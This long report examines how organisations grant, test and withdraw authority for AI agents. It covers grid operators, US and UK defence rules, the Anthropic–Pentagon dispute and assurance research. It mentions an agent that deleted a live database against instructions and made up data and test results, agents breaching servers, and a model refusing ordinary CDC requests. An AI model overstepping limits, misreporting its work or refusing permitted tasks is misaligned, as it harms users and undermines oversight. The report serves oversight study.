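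The AI keeps the column's level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff hope to reach 2%. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, through several maintenance shutdowns, without problems that ENEOS attributes to the model. All these results come from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Neither company reports how often the interlocks intervened, which would show how much of the safety record is due to the AI rather than the barriers around it.

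The plant allowed more autonomy than the preferred level in the December 2025 guidance, since nobody approves each valve movement. It still meets many of the later recommendations, including step-by-step testing, fixed limits and a return to conventional control. Human oversight is "on the loop", meaning that people monitor the system and can intervene, and they are backed by machinery that can react faster than a person.

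### Why the result doesn't carry over to language-model agents

The Yokkaichi controller adjusts two valves. It has no email account, can't install software and doesn't read documents that might contain hidden instructions. An attacker could still feed it false sensor readings, but it can issue so few commands that engineers can list and limit them. Engineers couldn't have made such a list for OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, because those agents could write and run new programs.

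A company could connect a language-model agent to the same two valves through the same limits. The interlocks would still protect the column from many errors, but the existing controller's good record would provide little evidence about the new agent. Language models may also respond too slowly for some control tasks. As with payments, limits on single commands can fail to prevent a harmful sequence. For example, a cooling agent could wear out a chiller by switching it on and off every five minutes, even if each command is permissible.

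Language-model agents have, however, started to advise grid operators. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that agents now check more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They flag anomalies and compare requests with past ones. Other agents answer questions about procedures and cite their sources. Human reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority.

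Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that supplies the system. He estimates that analysts need around 40 hours to review each day of outages, but doesn't report how much of that time the agents save or give an error rate. The agents don't switch equipment, so a mistake has to get past a reviewer before it can affect the grid.

Reviewers may pay less attention to requests that the agents haven't flagged. Suppose two power lines are due for maintenance on the same afternoon and a third can't carry the extra load. If the agents miss the conflict, their report may make the reviewer less likely to notice it. The same concern applies to a bank's memo-writing agent once the credit committee gets used to following it.

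Other grid organisations are working on the problem. At the conference session that Khuhro describes, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, warned that language models invent categories of grid data. It proposed that agents run conventional power-flow software, which calculates from the physics whether a line would overload. The American Public Power Association reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Texas RE (2026), a regional reliability body, put the risks of AI in grid operations on the agenda of a talk in March.

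Running the physics calculation on every request, even those an agent hasn't flagged, would give CAISO's reviewers a check unaffected by the language model's mistakes. It would catch the overloaded third line if the outage records and grid model are up to date.

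## The US defence department: office agents and autonomous weapons

The US defence department has separate rules for office software and weapons. When staff want an agent to draft reports or search files, an official has to accept the security risk of the system the agent runs on. When a weapon can choose its own targets, senior officials also have to decide whether commanders will keep enough control over the use of force. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so both names appear in documents and court cases.

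### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026) set up seven projects, two of which concern office work. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely. A third project, Agent Network, develops agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

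Hegseth has told the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include authorities to operate, testing and certification. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Anyone who refuses a data request from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days.

This reverses the usual burden under least privilege, where the person who wants access has to explain why the task needs it. The memo does let the AI office order the release of data only to users with a security clearance and a valid purpose, and the release must follow security guidelines. But a clearance belongs to a person, so an agent working for a cleared logistics officer could read far more than its task requires unless someone narrows the agent's own permissions.

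### How an authority to operate works

The department has long based its approvals on NIST's Risk Management Framework, which its Instruction 8510.01 adapts for military systems. The system's owner first rates how much damage would follow if outsiders read its data, someone altered the data, or the system stopped working. The owner then chooses and implements security controls to match that rating, and an assessor tests them.

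The results go to the authorising official in a package with a security plan, the assessor's report, and a list of remaining weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. Staff can prepare the decision, but neither they nor a contractor that built and runs the system can accept the risk on the official's behalf.

The official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions, allow only a test, or refuse. An ordinary authority to operate lasts up to three years. The official can withdraw it earlier, and a significant change to the system can require a new decision.

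Suppose a command wants an agent to prepare orders for aircraft parts. The official might authorise it for a year on condition that it can read stock records but can't submit an order. If the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model after six months, the agent may misread part numbers that it used to read correctly.

Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. The command might need several decisions a year if the official treated every new model as a significant change, but if none counted as significant, the approval would soon rest on tests of a model that nobody was using. In September 2025 the department announced a successor to its existing process, with more automation and constant monitoring. This continuous authorisation could replace the fixed expiry date, but someone would still have to decide which changes in a model's behaviour matter.

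The strategy also calls for faster reciprocity, in which one official relies on another's assessment instead of repeating it. This can save months of duplicate testing. Reciprocity works less well for an agent's permissions, because a second command might connect the same parts agent to the ordering system, a connection the first assessment did not cover.

Most of the evidence in these packages concerns security, which is separate from reliability. Anthropic, for example, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its Claude model received the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified work in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such certifications don't measure how often the model misreads a report. The department and its cloud suppliers therefore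 run separate evaluations before each new Claude model goes into operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers.

Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, describes a pilot in which the department uses agents to automate parts of its authority-to-operate approval process, including some of the long compliance documents. This could give security staff more time for testing. But agents could also write convincing descriptions of controls that nobody has installed, so assessors have to test the system as well as read the documents.

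The department has stricter rules for AI-written software. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that development teams remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models they used.

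### What GenAI.mil's agents do

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that it had more than one million unique users within two months. By 30 June it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer (cited by Edwards). In September, officials reported more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026). Harper (2026) puts the number of heavy users, or "power users", at about half a million.

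All these numbers come from the department. The early figure counts everyone who had ever used the portal, while the September figure counts only people who used it in a single week. Two million is about two-thirds of the workforce, so GenAI.mil is no longer a small trial.

The count of agents is harder to interpret because, on many commercial platforms, a "custom agent" can be a chatbot with saved instructions and a few documents that takes no action outside the chat. Some of the 100,000 may do much more, but the total doesn't show how many can change a record, send a message or enter another system. An authority to operate covers a system, so agents that staff build inside GenAI.mil would normally work under the portal's approval. One official would need more than 50 working years to examine every agent for an hour each.

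The known uses are mostly office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* lists research, analysing files and drone footage, writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), officials have also used the portal for reports to Congress. A draft doesn't commit the department to anything until a person sends it, but if an agent gets the cost of a weapons programme wrong and nobody checks, Congress may base a budget on the mistake.

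Gemini on GenAI.mil reportedly handles sensitive but unclassified data. Even without access to secrets, an agent could combine records in a revealing way. For example, fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and a rush order for cold-weather clothing might together show that a unit is about to deploy. Stanley planned to bring the portal to higher classification levels, where such mistakes would do more harm.

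In early reviews, some users liked the portal's help with administration, while others doubted that it could do much else. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", meaning tools that don't share data. If that was still true in late 2026, the separation limited both the agents' usefulness and the harm they could do.

New models have taken longer to arrive than Hegseth wanted. The department announced on 9 February that it would add ChatGPT, but the integration came 203 days later, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

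### Directive 3000.09 and weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

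The difference depends on who picks the target, not on how cleverly the weapon flies.

| What happens | Category | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one radar truck, and a drone finds its own way there and hits it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under the exemption for local defence |
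| An operator sends a drone to an area, where it attacks any radar that matches a stored pattern | Autonomous | Yes |

Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand, for example by choosing the area, the type of target and how long the weapon may search. A level appropriate over empty sea may be far too low in a city.

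The weapon must go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. It must work as expected against opponents who adapt and try to defeat it, and complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. The department must test it again after a substantial change.

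A weapon that needs the extra review must get senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

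Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need ordinary testing and legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against objects such as missiles. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, a person has three seconds to consider each. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a radar.

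The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, so it wouldn't cover an agent like those that entered Hugging Face's servers, even if the military had deployed the agent against an enemy. The directive also doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon system, including agents that only plan or advise. If a planning agent ranks 100 possible targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, the officer has 36 seconds for each one. Each weapon that carries out the strikes may still be semi-autonomous because a person selected its targets. The department needs a separate rule for the planning agent, such as a minimum amount of evidence that the officer must see.

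The department is moving towards more use of such agents. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

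A department official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This standard is stricter than the directive's, but it describes current practice, so the department could abandon it without changing the directive.

The April doctrine was a separate document and did not revise the directive. The January strategy didn't mention the directive, though it ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with Hegseth's instructions. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the definitions, which suggests that the 2023 version remained in force then. Pressure to revise the directive may soon grow. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines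 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it.

### Anthropic and the limits on Claude

A legal dispute arose in 2026 over the department's right to decide what its AI may do. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic had begun discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

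According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. It also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company accepted that military decisions belong to the defence department. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

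Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the department's lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Before the ban, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

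The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. Fox News reported his statement in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide on such uses.

The department has a good practical argument. A commander needs to know before an operation what the software will do and whether its use is permitted. If a contract banned "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it, lawyers might have to decide at short notice whether the ban covered a supervised defensive gun that the directive exempts from senior review. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves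 control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic's argument is also practical. US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons in themselves, and the department can change its own policy on them, Directive 3000.09. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not rule out a use for which the model is too unreliable. The company that trained and tested a model may know about failures that the customer hasn't yet seen. It can warn the customer without having the final decision, but a customer in a hurry may ignore a warning that isn't in the contract.

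Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract, because it couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter Claude or switch it off after deployment. A refusal learned in training, however, remains in the model wherever it is deployed. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of their requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

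The dispute escalated on 27 February 2026, when Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and it later ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached different results.

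| | California court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No retaliation; the contract dispute was the cause |
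| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and based its case on its loss of trust in the company. Lin also pointed out that the department had called Anthropic essential enough to justify compelling its services days before banning it. She noted that Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation.

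The D.C. court focused on training. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority reasoned that a supplier "manipulates" a product if it trains restrictions into it, whether its reasons are good or bad. The court accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The court instead relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

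The evidence in the California case makes the risk from updates look smaller. Anthropic can't quietly change a deployed Claude model. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department can test before use. But testing won't find every refusal, and one that appears only during a rare kind of operation would be hard to find and damaging.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive or subversive manipulation, not lawful restrictions that a supplier applies in good faith. National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could cover ordinary software features, such as a supplier's ability to send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The law already allowed the department to stop buying from Anthropic. The broader reading also lets the department keep the company out of other contractors' defence work.

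The D.C. ruling left the exclusion in force. The department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it on department work, but the ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision could expose US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later,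 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

A bank could run into the same problem without a political dispute. For example, its fraud agent might refuse to read messages that contain threats because the supplier trained the model to avoid violent material. The bank needs to discover this in testing, settle the permitted uses before it signs the contract, and have another model that can take over. Hegseth's strategy requires programme managers to build systems from parts they can replace quickly, which is good advice regardless of who is right about Claude.

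### Is delay a military risk?

The strategy's most important claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend. Graham reports that Stanley made a similar argument in September, when he rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

The argument for moving quickly is a serious one. If an opponent can plan an attack in an hour and defenders need a day, a careful approval process may lead to deaths. Soldiers also learn what an agent does badly by using it, so a department that waits for perfect evidence before using agents will never get that evidence. Even in peacetime, staff have to keep doing the work by hand until an agent is approved.

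Expected loss offers a way to compare waiting with acting. An extra test is worth doing if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > c · t

where p₀ is the chance of a serious failure without the test, p₁ is the chance after it, and L is the cost of the failure. The test takes t months, and each month of waiting costs c.

Suppose a test takes three months and each month of waiting costs $200,000 in staff time, or $600,000 in total. The test can't pay for itself if the agent drafts memos and its worst likely mistake would cost $100,000 to fix. If the agent orders aircraft parts, a failure that grounds a fleet might cost $50 million, so the test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than 1.2 percentage points.

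These numbers are invented, but the strategy gives no estimates for either side of the comparison. Its claim is plausible for a memo-writing agent but much harder to accept for a weapon, because a wrong strike cannot be reversed and can kill civilians or start a wider war. War can also make waiting much more harmful, so the comparison could favour either deploying a defensive weapon or waiting.

The military can get some of an agent's benefits while it waits to give the agent full authority. At the ENEOS plant in Japan, the AI made recommendations for six months before it controlled the valves. A planning agent could likewise suggest supply routes from its first day while officers compared its suggestions with their own. These comparisons would give the command evidence of how well the agent plans. This approach is harder to use for weapons, because opponents in a real war behave differently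 from those in exercises.

The case for caution is that the department can come to depend on AI tools before it has enough evidence that they are reliable. GenAI.mil grew from one million users to more than two million a week in about seven months. If offices stop training people to work without the portal, a commander may hesitate to switch it off even after learning of a serious fault, as a bank might with its own agents.

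The strategy could make this worse. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", and he wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. That gives project leaders a reason to increase usage even where the agent isn't much good. Mission impact could include the harm from errors, but the memo doesn't require an error rate or a count of near misses, though adding both would cause little delay.

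The department has also made arguments in court that are hard to reconcile with its strategy. In his memo on Anthropic, Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and may contain hidden biases. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If those concerns justify removing one company's model, they also justify careful testing of its replacements. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, co-wrote the joint guidance for organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

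The argument for speed is strongest for reversible office work, where a person can correct a bad draft, and for defence against attacks that are too fast for people to handle. For agents that recommend targets, the department has to show that officers still catch the agents' mistakes when they are tired and short of time. It could test this in exercises by planting known errors in the recommendations.

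### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence has one set of rules for AI in offices and in weapons. The rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024), cover AI from design to retirement. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Teams must assess ethical, safety and security risks and refer serious ones to more senior people.

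Britain's position on weapons is close to the American one. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. As in the US directive, people can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand.

Britain and the United States differ mainly in how they treat agents that don't control weapons. A British team that builds a planning agent has to consider its reliability and its effects on people. In the United States, the same agent can receive a security approval that reveals little about its judgement, while the weapons directive doesn't apply to it. Britain's broader rules could close this gap, but they also mean more work for a team whose agent only summarises meeting notes.

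## Assurance: evidence for granting, keeping and withdrawing access

Assurance is evidence that an agent and its controls work well enough for the authority the agent holds. A British team that has to assess its planning agent's reliability needs this evidence, and so does a bank whose examiner asks about assurance, one of the OCC's six pillars. Researchers proposed several ways of producing it in 2026, but they mostly tried them on existing datasets and in simulations, not in banks, armed forces or utilities.

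### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

An agent that gets 80% of cases right may be good enough if the organisation can tell which answers to check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests an agent together with the people who review its work. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

In the Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY) method, an organisation runs the agent on past cases of one job and scores the results by its own definition of success. It then looks for a rule for sending cases to people that achieves the reliability it needs at the lowest cost. Finally, it freezes the rule and tests it on cases it didn't use to choose the rule.

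In a clinical audit, for example, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It states how confident it is, and any answer below a chosen confidence threshold goes to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, using half to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it.

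The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rule accepted 70.4% of the test cases, and about 84% of those were right. With a_h at 90%, R comes to 85.6%.

Qualifying requires the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, not just the estimate, to clear the target, which was 76% in the main comparison.

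| System | Right without review (first half) | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

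Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but at 1,000 audits a day GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5 because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across all its cases, too few to separate correct answers from wrong ones, so people would have to check every answer.

A 76% target would be far too low for releasing payments, and higher targets quickly remove most of the saving. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

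The 90% success rate for reviewers is an assumption, because the dataset doesn't record what clinicians would have decided on every case sent to them. Chatrath and colleagues calculate how far that rate could fall before each system failed to qualify. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers got only 67.7% of their cases right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89.0%, so a drop of just over one percentage point would disqualify it. The cases that reach reviewers may be harder than average, which could lower their success rate.

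The basic method treats all failures as equal. An organisation can add a limit on severe losses, and a bank would need one because paying $200,000 to a fraudster is worse than paying a $200 invoice a day late.

### Estimating from process logs

READY requires a working agent and cases with known answers. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) offers a method that needs only records of how people and software did the work, so an organisation can use it before it has an agent. The paper applies the method to a multinational company's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million recorded steps.

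They describe each situation in the log by the latest step, the type of item, the sum involved, whether a person or a program acted, and whether the invoice had to match a delivery. For each situation, they count what happened next. A person takes over if the log has fewer than 50 examples, if the sums are large, or if the next step varies too much. They measure that variety by its entropy,

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

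where p is the share of times each next step followed. If one step always follows, H is zero. If four steps are equally common, H is 2 bits.

With a limit of 2 bits, an agent could take 72.2% of the steps alone, but only 49.6% of cases would finish without a person's involvement. At 1.5 bits, the figures are 53.3% and 7.1%. Because a single doubtful step is enough to bring someone in, a supplier's claim that its agent handles most steps is weak evidence of how many staff the organisation still needs.

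Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated a simple agent that always takes the most common next step. They trained it on the first 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. At the 2-bit limit, 63.7% of the steps it took alone matched the log, close to the predicted 67.5%. It got through 49.6% of cases without a mismatch, but people had to step in 2.26 times per case on average. It completed only 16.1% of cases with no mismatch and no help.

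A language-model agent that reads the invoice might do much better. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because staff may have had two acceptable options, and a match may repeat an old error. The log is better evidence of which parts of a job are hard to hand over. In this company, the step after a change to an order's approval was especially hard to predict. Thirty-three situations, mostly around creating orders and recording goods and invoices, made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases included at least one. Clearer rules for those situations would let many more cases through.

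A bank or a water company with good records could try this method cheaply and then run READY on the most promising tasks.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a bank wants to show that its payment agent fails less than once in 1,000 payments. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the bank needs enough clean trials that an agent failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

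0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The usual shortcut for estimating how many failure-free trials are needed is to divide 3 by the claimed failure rate. A claim of 1 failure in 10,000 trials therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, the bank needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim.

Even if a system got all 375 of READY's test cases right, the result would therefore support only a claim that its rate of unsafe actions is below 0.8%. That would just meet the requirement for the refund operation described earlier, which was a rate below about 0.84%.

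The trials must also be separate cases that resemble the real work. Running 30 invoices 100 times each doesn't amount to 3,000 trials, so Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs of one case as a single case.

A new model weakens the claim because the 2,995 trials tested the old one. If the new model fails on one in 100 payments, a check of 30 payments would still find no failures 74% of the time. An organisation that had to put a new model into use within 30 days of its public release, as Hegseth wants the US defence department to do, would need to run about 100 trials a day to repeat all 2,995 in time.

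Changing the task has a similar effect. Thousands of domestic invoices processed without error are weak evidence about foreign ones, where account numbers and tax rules differ. Fraud is even harder to test for, because a fraudster looks for the one kind of invoice that gets through and then sends it repeatedly.

Chatrath and colleagues set out what an organisation has to redo after a change. If only the reliability target or the cost of a review changes, it can recalculate from its existing records. If the definition of success changes, it may be able to rescore old runs. If the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes materially, it has to run the agent again.

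### Authority that shrinks when its evidence lapses

Retesting helps only if the agent's authority shrinks in the meantime. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that reduces this authority automatically. The agent's owner sets a limit on its authority, and the software determines what the agent may currently do within that limit, based on evidence that is valid and applicable. A genuine, recent test report may no longer apply if the agent now runs on a different model.

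Evidence can also lapse when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a firm tests a trading agent under certain assumptions about market conditions, and then the market is severely disrupted. The software might lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each order, or let the agent only recommend trades. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never above the ceiling.

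Orders waiting in a queue need separate treatment. Suppose the agent places an order under version 41 of its authority, but before the order goes out, the trading limit falls and version 42 takes effect. A checkpoint next to the broker's system rejects the order because it carries the old version number. A check that looked only for edits to the policy would let the order through, since nobody had edited it.

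Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker. The tests covered cases where authority should shrink or recover, changes that should have no effect, and outdated orders. They show that the software follows its rules in one domain, but Shajari doesn't claim that the software prevents harm in general.

The hardest part in practice would be listing what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody recorded that a payment agent's tests relied on a fraud-screening service, the agent would keep its full authority when that service went down. The US defence department's plan to replace fixed-term authority to operate with constant monitoring raises the same problem.

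### Incidents that cluster

Withdrawing authority after an incident is easier than deciding when to give it back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one error makes another more likely soon afterwards. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results may then mislead it further.

One set of records covers 163 sessions in which coding agents worked on software. Another covers 950 runs of agents on multi-step tasks, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both sets, a model that took account of recent incidents predicted later ones better than a similar model that ignored them.

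The models belong to a family called Hawkes processes, which seismologists also use for aftershocks. A simple version is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where λ is the current rate of incidents, μ is the normal rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, α is how much an incident raises the rate, and β is how quickly that effect fades.

Suppose an agent normally has one incident per 100 hours of work, and each incident raises that rate by four, an increase that halves every three hours. Just after an incident the rate is five, and three hours later it is three. If a second incident happens then, the rate jumps to seven. An organisation that accepts a rate of two would wait six hours after a single incident, but almost eight after the second of this pair.

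The evidence for clustering is preliminary. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the labels in the coding data are provisional. Their test of the coding model uses only 52 incidents in 78 sessions. Errors may also cluster partly because some tasks are hard throughout, although the models partly adjust for context. In that case, waiting wouldn't help, and the organisation should take the agent off the task.

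If errors do cluster because one error leads to another, correcting the latest mistake isn't enough to justify restoring the agent's autonomy. Someone should also check the agent's notes for false information. An agent that has recorded a false supplier balance will use it again when it is switched back on, however long it has been off. Clearing its notes and restarting from the original records may work better than waiting.

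In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already made up data and test results. Yan and colleagues cite the case as a reason to treat earlier incidents as warnings.

They also used a simulation to train software that decides when a person should take over and when to hand control back. The software scored better than leaving either the AI or a person in charge throughout. How often it put a person in charge depended heavily on the simulation's assumptions. In runs that began with the AI in control, a person was in charge 0.9% of the time when the effect of incidents on later ones was set at half the standard value, and 73.6% of the time when it was set at one and a half times that value. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the time a person was in charge from 76.0% to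 13.7%.

The simulation assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. OpenAI's first record of the Medicare portal breach came 54 days after it happened, so a rule based on recent incidents would have had nothing to act on during that time. The switching is also too gradual to serve as an emergency stop. Nobody has reported using this method in a bank, a defence body or a utility, but any of them could require a supervised period without incidents before restoring an agent's authority.

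### What human reviewers catch

Most of these methods rely on people for the cases the agent shouldn't handle alone. The best measurements of how well people handle them come from software development, where agents have been requesting permission the longest.

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments, summarised in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, a setting in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

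Anthropic wanted to turn auto mode on by default, and the experiment supported that decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also acknowledges that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". A payments clerk might be more careful, but even a clerk who caught four times as many such requests would miss nearly half of them.

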